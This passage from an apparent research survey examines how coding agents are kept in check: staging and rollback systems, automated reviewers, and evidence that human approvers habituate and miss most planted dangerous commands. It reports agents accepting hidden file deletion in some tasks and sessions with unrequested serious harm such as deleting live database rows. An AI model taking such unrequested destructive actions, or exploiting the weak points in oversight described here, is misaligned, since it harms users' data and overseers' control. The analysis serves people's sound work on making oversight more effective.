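Planarian records compensating actions for databases. It saves the old rows before a change and notes which rows are new afterwards, so that it can later restore the old rows and delete the new ones. This made each database request take 1.3 times as long but added less than 0.3 percent to total time, because requests are short. Planarian rejects any request that it cannot compensate for. The prototype works only with SQL databases and assumes that nobody else is changing the agent's data.

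Holding an action back avoids having to correct its effects later. Guo and colleagues class Cordon, which groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, with designs that delay the commit or correct effects afterwards.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The Atomix system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later and the agent needs the providers' replies. It holds the email and gives the agent a placeholder reply saying that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. If everything succeeds, it sends the email at commit.

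Atomix's bookkeeping adds almost no time. A step took 7.7 microseconds with Atomix and 0.8 without, a difference of about 0.014 percent of a 50-millisecond tool call. A set of simulated customer-service tasks took 163.9 seconds with Atomix and 171.2 without, so any slowdown was too small to detect.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tried 500 times to send an email that the system should block, for example because an earlier step had failed. Atomix blocked all 500, and in a matching test it delivered all 500 legitimate emails. A system that acts first and compensates later sent 400 of the unwanted emails. Atomix's protection added microseconds, but it depended on someone having classified the action correctly. When the researchers gave the email the wrong class, Atomix let 300 through. Such mistakes are a realistic worry, since Waghmare and Sufi changed many of their own draft labels on review.

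The microsecond measurements also leave out the most obvious drawback of staging an email, which is that it arrives late. If a person has to approve the commit, the recipient may get the message a day later. Until then, the agent has to work without a real reply. It can draft the next paragraph of a report while an email waits, but it can't enter a receipt number for a payment that nobody has made yet. Tasks in which later steps depend on real results need either several smaller commits or an early irreversible step.

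A commit can also fail partway. If a transaction contains two irreversible actions, Atomix releases them one at a time, so the first may succeed while the second keeps failing. Atomix then reports a partial commit, but it cannot undo the first action.

### Staged work that goes out of date

Other people may change the things staged work depends on before it is committed. If a colleague edits a file after YoloFS has copied it, the agent's copy lacks that edit, and the commit could overwrite it. Waghmare and Sufi caused the same damage by rolling back a shared document. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other systems.

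The risk grows with the wait. If other people change a record at random, λ times an hour on average, the chance that it has changed after *t* hours is

1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>.

If a record changes once every eight hours on average (an invented rate), the chance that it has changed since the agent staged its work is 0.2 percent after a minute, 12 percent after an hour and 86 percent after 16 hours. So when an agent stages work in the evening for someone to approve the next morning, the record will usually have changed by then.

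A commit guard is a check that runs just before a commit. The simplest kind aborts the transaction if anything the agent read has since changed. Atomix does this by giving each resource a version number that goes up with every committed change. It records the number when the agent reads the resource and compares it with the current number at the commit. If the two differ, Atomix aborts the transaction and the agent tries again with the new information.

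Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on simulated retail orders that some agents tried to cancel while others tried to change the delivery address. Without protection, four agents using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced three conflicts per run, and eight agents produced seven. Atomix and a simpler version check both prevented every conflict, but the version check rejected three commits per run with four agents and seven with eight.

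Another way to prevent conflicts is to lock out all other agents until one has finished. With a single lock for everything, 64 agents working on unrelated orders waited an average of about 2.4 seconds per task, even though each agent's planning was only a 50-millisecond pause. Atomix locks each order separately, and its agents did not wait. The wait also depends on how long planning takes. In a combined test with contested orders and injected failures, Atomix's average wait was 0.1 milliseconds with simulated planning, but 635 milliseconds per run with real model calls, which took about 0.7 seconds each.

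Aborting on any change can waste good work. Suppose an agent stages an order for 10 chairs after reading that 40 are in stock, and another customer then buys 3. The stock record now has a new version number, so a strict guard aborts the order even though 37 chairs remain. A narrower guard would check only that at least 10 chairs are available, since the order relied on nothing else. It would let this order through but abort it if the stock fell to 8.

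Let *u* be the chance that a record changes before the commit, *r* the share of those changes that affect a fact the agent relied on, and *W* the work needed to try again. A strict guard then wastes on average

*u*(1 − *r*)*W*

per attempt. If *u* is 40 percent, *r* is 10 percent and *W* is five minutes, that comes to 1.8 minutes, and the second attempt may go out of date as well.

The narrower guard has a different drawback, which is that someone has to list every fact that matters. If the order also depended on the price and nobody wrote that down, the guard would let the order through after a price rise. Mohammadi and colleagues measured a related mistake and found that 66 of 200 trials ended in a conflict when they defined the resources used by an action too narrowly. No trials did when the definitions were too broad, but broad definitions make unrelated tasks wait for each other.

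A version check can also miss a bad action when nothing has changed. In a test of requests with invalid content, Atomix on its own committed all 22 actions. When the researchers added a custom check of each action's content, it committed none. A content check could express the chair rule, but Atomix runs it in addition to the version check, so Atomix would still abort the order for 10 chairs. Developers who want the narrower guard would have to relax the version check and trust their list of facts.

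### What the benchmarks leave out

These systems also take work to build and maintain. YoloFS has about 10,700 lines of code and DeltaBox about 5,600. Dong and colleagues needed another 500 to 2,200 lines to connect DeltaBox to each of several agent systems. Atomix has about 2,000 lines, plus about 17 for each tool it supervises. A method in which every tool has its own steps for trying, confirming and cancelling an action needs about 50 lines per tool. These counts understate the effort, because a developer must first find out what each service does when someone cancels a request, and check again when the service changes.

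Snapshots also take up space. When DeltaBox discarded nothing, its memory use grew to 4.7 times the starting level within 28 snapshots. Most steps only read files, and skipping the snapshots after them avoided much of this growth, but the agent must repeat those steps if it goes back to one of them. YoloFS keeps even work the agent has abandoned so the user can inspect it, and someone must decide how long to store it.

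A staged environment can differ from the real one. Planarian can copy an agent's files and programs into a separate branch for an experiment, but it bars the copy from using the connection to an outside database unless that database also supports branches. This protects the real data, but the agent can't test its changes against the live database from that branch. Code that works in the branch may fail after the commit, and the overhead figures don't include the work of fixing it.

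Artificial conditions can also exaggerate the benefits. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30 percent of tool calls fail in one test, a rate chosen as a stress test rather than an estimate of normal use. Atomix finished 57 percent of 30 retail tasks without leaving stray effects, compared with 0 to 7 percent for most alternatives. Restoring a saved state and replaying the steps did about as well, at 53 percent. With no injected failures, Atomix finished 6 of 10 tasks and an unprotected agent finished 5.

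The overhead figures also exclude the time people spend reviewing staged changes, which could easily exceed all the computing time. YoloFS committed the 100,000 files in the kernel test in 3.5 seconds, but a person who spent one second reviewing each file would need almost 28 hours. Many of those files probably came straight from the original code or the build, and a reviewer could skip them but might miss a harmful change.

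Zhong and colleagues also gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. YoloFS listed the changes after each command, and the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3 it accepted the damage as part of the job. In one of these, a script copied a project to a new folder and then deleted the original source code. Zhong and colleagues count all 3 as correctable because the changes were still staged, but they did not test whether a person would notice the problem. The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. A user with a much longer list could easily make the same mistake.

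## Experiments on whether people read confirmation requests

Staging and confirmation requests both depend on a person noticing a harmful change before it takes effect. In the YoloFS tests, an agent accepted staged damage in 3 of 11 tasks, but nobody tested whether a person would have done better. In 2026 Anthropic ran a much larger test of how people respond to confirmation requests, and most participants approved a dangerous command. Older experiments with phone and browser warnings help explain this result, though people were far more careful in some of them.

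### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one confirmation request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

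The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, a detection rate of 13.6 percent. The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Readers can calculate how often the two made the same mistake by combining these totals with the number of disagreements Anthropic reports.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
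|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. If these testers had checked everything the reviewer allowed, the detection rate would have risen only from 89 to 89.6 percent.

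With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6 percent by only about two points in either direction. The comparison with the automated reviewer is less reliable. Anthropic sells the product that did better, and it published the experiment in the article announcing that the product would become the default. It does not report how often the testers or the automated reviewer refused harmless commands in these sessions, and a reviewer that refused everything would detect every dangerous command. The planted commands may also have been easier for the automated reviewer to detect, because auto mode checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, and a command that researchers insert into a session probably doesn't. Dangerous commands that an agent produces by itself are often closer to the request, like the deletion of shared branches after a user asked for a clean-up. The automated reviewer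 detected 83 percent of the 52 dangerous actions described earlier.

It is also unclear how much the testers knew about code. Anthropic calls the same 1,053 people "professional testers" in the text of its article and "paid developers" in a chart caption. This matters because someone who can't read a shell command has little chance of recognising a dangerous one, however attentive they are.

If the 13.6 percent were typical, asking in the earlier example of a one-hour repair would save time only when more than about 1 action in 24 is harmful, rather than about 1 in 180. Both figures assume that the user spends twenty seconds on each request, but a user who approves out of habit spends less. At two seconds, the threshold is about 1 in 245, so asking can still save time on average even when users approve carelessly and let most of the harm through.

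### Did the testers' attention decline?

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic presents this as a decline in human performance as sessions get longer. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and do not show how any one person's attention changed over time.

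The comparison would be good evidence of approval fatigue if the researchers had chosen the position of the dangerous command at random. Anthropic says only that the swap happened "partway through each session", and does not say whether the position was random. If the swap always came after half an hour, a tester who approved requests without reading them might have seen 60 by then, and a careful one only 20. The group with 50 or more earlier requests would contain more careless people, so its refusal rate would be lower even if nobody's attention had declined. Random positions would remove most of this problem, though the analysis would still have to count testers who finished before their assigned position.

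The automated reviewer blocked about the same share of commands early and late, so the later ones were probably not harder to recognise. Anthropic does not give the number of testers in each group. If only 100 testers saw the command after 50 or more requests, the 5 percent would represent five people.

### What repetition does to attention

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and fell further after that. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance.

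Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), followed 15 people over five days. Each day they lay in a scanner for half an hour while a camera tracked their eyes. They saw 20 ordinary warnings four times each, another 20 in four changing designs, and pictures of everyday software, and they rated how serious each warning was. New pictures appeared throughout so the researchers could distinguish habituation from tiredness. Participants' gaze paused at an average of 9.1 places per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

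People who look less at a familiar warning may still remember what it says and obey it, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 102 students installed apps on their own phones over three weeks. Each weekday, the students chose three apps from what they believed was an independent app store. Before each installation, a screen listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to a credit card or deleting photos, and had tested them on the list. Students who installed too many such apps could lose their course credit.

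The students saw fewer than five of these screens a day. Those who always saw the same design rejected 87 percent of the risky apps at the start and 55 percent at the end. Those who saw changing designs went from 87 percent to 76 percent. Because the researchers assigned the designs at random, the changing appearance very probably caused the difference. The cause of the overall decline is less certain. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have concluded that the risks weren't real. But this was true of both groups, so it can't explain why one declined more than the other.

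This experiment followed the same people over time, so it provides what the comparison between Anthropic's testers lacks. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of rejecting a risky app (rejections divided by installations) after *n* warnings of the same design are

starting odds × e<sup>−0.027*n*</sup>.

After 50 warnings, the odds are 26 percent of their starting value, or 55 percent for changing designs, where the exponent is −0.012*n*. The fall from 17 to 5 percent among Anthropic's testers also leaves the odds at 26 percent of their earlier value. The close match is partly luck, since the students had nights and weekends to recover and "50 or more" covers sessions of very different lengths. Still, a decline of this size is about what one would expect from habituation, whether or not the positions in Anthropic's study were random.

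The students began by rejecting 87 percent of the risky apps, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only 17 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The students knew which four permissions to look for, and 37 percent of the warnings they saw contained one. The testers had no such list, and each session included only one planted dangerous request. Repetition can explain why people get worse, but the testers were already missing most of the dangerous commands near the start.

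### Permission screens that few people read

Users of ordinary Android phones also paid little attention from the start. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and watched others install an app on their own phones. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and users had to accept all of them or give up the app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew they were there, and ten had never noticed them. The observed group was small, but the share who looked, about 17 percent, was close to the 17.5 percent of survey respondents who said they had looked the last time they installed an app.

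Three of the ten people who knew about the permissions said they had stopped reading them. About 90 percent of apps requested at least one permission, so the permission screen did little to help people tell a suspicious app from a normal one. One woman had worried about apps that tracked her location until she found that many of the apps she installed requested permission to do so.

People who did read the list often misunderstood it. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered three questions about permissions correctly. Android showed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew that it let the app place calls. Confirmation requests from coding agents can be just as hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of damage in which the request had shown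 the user a command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows the script to run whatever code it contains.

### Browser warnings that most people obey

The largest study of whether people pay attention to warnings found that they sometimes do. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded what happened after more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings, shown during normal browsing to users who had agreed to share data. Some warnings concerned sites that install harmful software (malware) or impersonate other sites to steal passwords (phishing). Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't confirm that it had a private connection to the right site. Users could always leave the site, or dismiss the warning and continue.

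| Type of warning | Dismissed in Firefox | Dismissed in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed Firefox's malware warning almost 93 percent of the time, slightly better than the automated reviewer did with Anthropic's planted commands. The two figures measure different tasks, but they show that human attention is not inherently limited to a low detection rate. Chrome's results varied more than Firefox's, with users ignoring its malware warning between 11.2 and 24.9 percent of the time, depending on the week. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues put the average at about a fifth in *Your Reputation Precedes You*.

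Akhawe and Felt give a likely reason for this variation. When a well-known site carried an advertisement from a malicious source, Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning, which users may not have believed because they trusted the site. Firefox blocked the advertisement and showed no warning. A coding agent can similarly block one dangerous step and continue with the rest of the task, so the user has fewer warnings to evaluate.

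### Why some warnings work better than others

The malware and phishing warnings were nearly always right. SSL warnings were often false alarms caused by harmless sites that had been set up badly, and earlier research had found such errors on 20 percent of the thousand most popular sites that used SSL. Ignoring a warning that is usually wrong can be sensible. Confirmation requests from agents are false alarms far more often, because most of the actions they cover are harmless. If 1 request in 100 is dangerous and each takes twenty seconds to read, a perfectly attentive user spends 33 minutes reading for every dangerous action caught. At 1 in 1,000, the figure is over five and a half hours. No experiment cited here varied only the share of false alarms, so its effect is plausible but not separately measured.

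The evidence on frequency is better. In an online experiment cited by Vance and colleagues, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014) showed people the same message at four rates. Showing it more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in its text to a third. In a similar experiment the year before, 14 percent immediately noticed such a change after a rapid series of messages, close to the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. The Chrome records fit this pattern. Akhawe and Felt found that users dismissed the most common type of SSL error 82 percent of the time and a less common one, an expired certificate, 57 percent of the time. About half of users who dismissed the common error did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the expired certificate. But expired certificates tend to appear on sites that used to work, so surprise may have made people pause.

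Designers often try to slow people down by making a warning harder to dismiss. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks to dismiss and Chrome's took one, and Firefox users obeyed the warning more often. The extra clicks may not be the reason, because Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed more of them. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on an SSL warning, 84 percent also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary. Other field studies found that extra steps increased obedience by 2 to 15 percent, depending on how complicated the steps were.

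Part of the gap between the browsers arises because Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and dismisses one, a rate of 50 percent. In Chrome she sees ten and dismisses nine, a rate of 90 percent for the same behavior. Likewise, if one agent remembers permissions and another asks every time, a difference in their approval rates may be a poor measure of how carefully their users read.

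Visual design can change behaviour even when people don't understand the message. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote Chrome's warning in simpler language, put the safe choice on a bright blue button and moved the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". In 7,537 short survey responses, people still showed poor understanding of the new text, as they did of other browsers' warnings. But the share of users who chose the safe option rose by nearly 30 percentage points in a field experiment, and from 37 to 62 percent after Google released the new design. A version of Firefox's warning, shown in Chrome, had raised the share only to 44 percent.

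This method works because a browser's designers want nearly everyone to give the same answer, which an agent's designers usually don't. If they pushed users towards refusing every request, users would block a lot of harmless work, and if they made approval the easy choice, they would encourage the habit that the request is meant to prevent. A design that favours refusal makes sense only for actions that are likely to be harmful, such as sending a password outside the company. For routine commands, users need enough information to tell a good request from a bad one, and text about the specific problem can help. Chrome described the type of SSL error in the main warning, and the share of users who dismissed it varied by 24 percentage points between error types. Firefox listed the errors in a second window, where users confirmed their choice at nearly the same rate whatever the error was.

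### People protecting their own systems

Anthropic's testers had little to lose by approving a dangerous command, whereas a programmer at work could lose a week's code or a customer database. In an experiment that Akhawe and Felt review, Schechter and colleagues (2007) showed 57 people a browser warning as they logged in to a bank's website. Some used their own passwords, and others played a role and used invented ones. The warning failed to stop 53 percent of all participants, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords. In another laboratory study, more than 40 percent of participants said that being in a lab had influenced them to dismiss a warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

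If having something to lose reduced approval of dangerous commands by the same proportion as the fall from 53 to 36 percent, Anthropic's testers would have approved about 59 percent of the commands and refused 41 percent. That is three times the measured detection rate but less than half the automated reviewer's. This estimate is rough because the 53 percent includes the people who used their own passwords, so the true effect of the stakes was larger, and because logging in to a bank once is very different from answering dozens of requests from a coding agent.

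Owning the device doesn't guarantee attention either. The Android users who overlooked permissions were using their own phones, and so were the students whose rejections fell to 55 percent. Technical skill may make people less cautious. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, dismissed 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent among Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that such users may feel more confident about their security. But Linux users dismissed fewer of Chrome's malware warnings than Windows users did.

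Laboratory and field studies agree more about how attention changes than about its overall level. Vance and colleagues found a similar decline in the scanner and on the students' phones. Several of these experiments used random assignment, so repetition and design probably cause some of the differences in behaviour. But people could catch well over 13.6 percent of dangerous commands on their own systems, particularly if they know the project and see few requests.

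Researchers could measure whether people read confirmation requests by planting fake dangerous ones, at random positions, in the normal work of programmers who had agreed to take part. As in Anthropic's study, they would change only the text of the request, so approving it couldn't run anything dangerous. They would also have to record how often the same people refused harmless requests. The fake requests would have to be rare, because participants who expected a test every day would probably read more carefully than usual.

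## What approval records from deployed agents show

Companies that sell coding agents can record how users answer confirmation requests in their normal work, where, unlike in an experiment, a mistake may damage a real project. But these records don't show which requests users should have refused, so a high approval rate is hard to interpret.

### How often users refuse

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of confirmation requests. In August, it reported 97 percent. The two figures may not be comparable, because Anthropic did not state which users and requests it counted, or how it treated people who approved a command and chose not to see similar requests again. If both measured the same thing, the refusal rate would have fallen by more than half in five months.

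The people and requests behind the figures may also have changed. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March, so the people still answering requests by hand in August may have differed from those who did so earlier. Allow-rules also affect the refusal rate, much as Firefox's memory of past decisions affected its dismissal rate. If a user who refuses 3 of every 100 requests adds an allow-rule that removes 50 routine ones, her refusal rate doubles to 6 percent, even though she reads the remaining requests no more carefully.

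Users respond very differently to plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic infers that users examine plans more closely, and that many are "clicking through reflexively" when they see an individual request. That may be right, but a plan also gives users more to object to. If a plan contained 16 independent decisions and a user had a 3 percent chance of objecting to each, she would reject 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or 39 percent, of plans while paying the same attention to every decision. Users also lose little of the agent's work when they reject a plan.

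### Two users who refuse 3 percent

Let *b* be the share of requests that deserve refusal, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Then

refusal rate = *d* · *b* + *f* · (1 − *b*).

Anthropic's August figure of 3 percent is only a total. The table uses invented numbers to show how two very different users could produce it. Both see the same 1,000 requests, 30 of which should be refused.

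| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, of the 30 requests that deserve it | 27 | 4 |
| Refuses, of the 970 harmless requests | 3 | 26 |
| Total refused | 30 | 30 |
| Wrongly approves | 3 | 26 |

The careful user has a detection rate of 90 percent and refuses 0.3 percent of harmless requests. The careless user has a detection rate of 13 percent, about the same as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, and refuses 2.7 percent of harmless requests, perhaps because she misreads some and wants the agent to take a different approach in others.

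A user who approves almost everything by habit could also refuse 3 percent of requests if bad requests were more common. If 200 of 1,000 requests were bad, she would reach that rate by refusing only 27 of them and 3 harmless ones. The refusal rate still limits how common bad requests can be, because *d* · *b*, the share of all requests that are both bad and detected, cannot exceed 3 percent. If users detect 90 percent of bad requests, at most 3.3 percent of requests can be bad, but if they detect 13.6 percent, the share could be as high as 22 percent.

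An attentive reviewer should approve nearly everything when bad requests are rare. In the tests described earlier, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions and 83 percent of dangerous ones. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of all actions, a higher share than the users approve.

Records of automated refusals are just as ambiguous. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 checked actions, all of them safe, would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one block.

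A company could measure how attentively users review requests by asking independent experts to judge a random sample, without telling them what the users had decided. The sample would have to be large if bad requests are rare. If 1 in 1,000 requests were bad, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten bad ones.

### Harm in sessions with manual approval

Anthropic also looked for harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of these sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

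Manual approval evidently does not prevent all serious harm. The comparison between the two modes is weaker evidence, because users choose their mode and may choose differently for different work. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may have run under an allow-rule, so that nobody read a request before the damage occurred.

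### What users say they read

Surveys can show how people divide their attention between requests, although respondents may overstate their care. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. Some chose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

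But 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A user who skims read requests but studies delete requests may approve 97 percent of all requests and still catch most of the dangerous ones. This strategy fails when a harmful command looks routine, as in the 31 reports that Zhong and colleagues found.

A second survey suggests that some developers often approve even sensitive actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of action, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 36 percent for access to the internet or outside services and 21 percent, the lowest of the seven, for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

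Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who approve freely may run into more problems, so the gap does not show that awareness makes people careless. The sample was also not representative, since the researchers recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform.

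### How reviewers of agent-written code change

The best records of how individual people change over time come from reviews of finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on public GitHub projects. The reviewers submitted 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months in 2025. A review could approve the code, request changes or only comment, so the approval rates are not comparable with Anthropic's.

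Approval rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. About half of the reviewers approved more often over time, and 28 percent approved less often. The researchers also divided the reviews into ten groups by how experienced the reviewer was with agent-written code. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent from the least experienced group to the most experienced, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

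To test whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7 percent for agent-written code and 37.8 percent for human-written code. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the rate for agent-written code was 10 percentage points higher.

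General leniency therefore cannot explain the rise. But the comparison is between groups of reviews, because too few people had reviewed enough agent-written and human-written code in both periods to track individual reviewers. The human-written code may also have changed. If programmers increasingly gave easy jobs to agents, the pull requests they still wrote themselves would have been harder to approve.

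Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the change. Reviewers may have learned from good results that agents deserve more trust. Growing workloads may have made reviews slower and more likely to end in approval. Or reviewers may have become habituated and stopped checking as closely. They favour habituation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

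That evidence is weaker than it looks. Reviewers often use comments to point out problems, so an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes, however carefully the reviewer has read the code. If agents wrote better code over time, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers paid the same attention. All four main agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality over time, but they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

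In these records, approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is evidence against steady improvement in the agents. But reviewers gain experience over time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The typical size of pull requests stayed about the same, but a change of the same size can still contain fewer mistakes. Counting the bugs later found in approved code would be a better test, because the share of approved changes with bugs should have risen if reviewers had merely stopped checking.

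Even if habituation explains the change, it may not apply equally to confirmation requests. Developers who are careful with code are apparently not much more careful with actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

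### How long people take to respond

Yu and colleagues' data also provide one of the few field measurements of how long agents' work waits for a person. The median time from opening a pull request to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. Reviewers may have had a growing backlog or put off routine pull requests from agents, or agents may have submitted more work when reviewers were away. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading.

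Whatever the cause, the longer wait makes staged work more likely to be out of date. At the invented rate used earlier, the chance is 39 percent after 3.9 hours and over 80 percent after 13.5 hours.

Waits within a working session are much shorter but still take up most of it. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, from one week in June 2026. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. In sessions with more than one turn (a user's message and everything the agent does in response), the time between turns made up a median of 80.1 percent of the session, compared with 13.7 percent for the model's work and 2 percent for its tools.

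During that time, the user might be reading the result, planning the next step or eating lunch. The 80.1 percent also excludes most waits for approval, because a confirmation request usually appears in the middle of a turn, so it doesn't measure the time spent waiting for confirmation. It does show that people are often slow to return to an agent that has stopped, and an agent that stops to ask a question may have to wait just as long.

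Long waits can also increase computing costs. Services that run language models temporarily store their processing of the conversation so far, so the model doesn't have to repeat it. When Copilot users replied within two minutes, the service could typically reuse this processing for at least 95 percent of the text it sent to the model. The figure was about 70 percent after two to ten minutes and 5 percent or less after more than ten. A typical request contained 68,000 tokens, so a late reply can mean processing tens of thousands of tokens again. Liu and colleagues measured waits between turns, but an equally long wait for approval would probably have the same effect.

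### Interruptions and corrections

Anthropic concludes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they move from approving every step to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

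This interpretation is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more interventions, and people who found the agent frustrating may have left before reaching 750 sessions. The higher interruption rate also doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions, because none of the five reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting is specifically about preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, followed by complaints that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, at 17 percent.

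Independent records show that users often object to what an agent has done. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns. They pushed back on the result of about 46 percent of prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. A language model classified these responses, so the 46 percent figure is approximate, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical.

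Users who approve almost every confirmation request may therefore still check the results, although this offers little protection when an action is irreversible.

The two studies differ on how often Claude Code asks for clarification. Anthropic found that it asks more often than users interrupt it, while Baumann and colleagues found that it asks in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupt it. The studies cover different users and periods, and neither can show whether Claude Code asked at the right moments.

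### Agents outside coding

There are far fewer records from other kinds of work. Anthropic's autonomy study also examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and fields such as customer service, sales and finance for no more than a few percent each. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify each call from its context. By that classification, 73 percent of calls had a person involved in some way and 0.8 percent were irreversible. The study counted sending an email to a customer as irreversible, but Zhai and colleagues would class it as compensable.

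People were involved in 67 percent of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. All these figures are upper limits, because in manual checks Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. They also count people who were involved without approving anything, so they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. However, Anthropic could not see whether someone at the customer's company reviewed the work later.

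None of the records cited here includes an approval rate for agents that book travel, answer customers or move money. Results from coding may be a poor guide to these uses. Anthropic notes that people can run code to see whether it works, but that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Users in those fields would find it harder to discover that they had approved something they should have refused.

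## How often an agent should ask: a model and a user study

Users approve nearly every confirmation request and seem to read later ones less carefully. If an agent asked less often, each request might get more attention, but a mistake could spread further before anyone saw it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treated this trade-off as a scheduling problem and tested their solution on 48 people.

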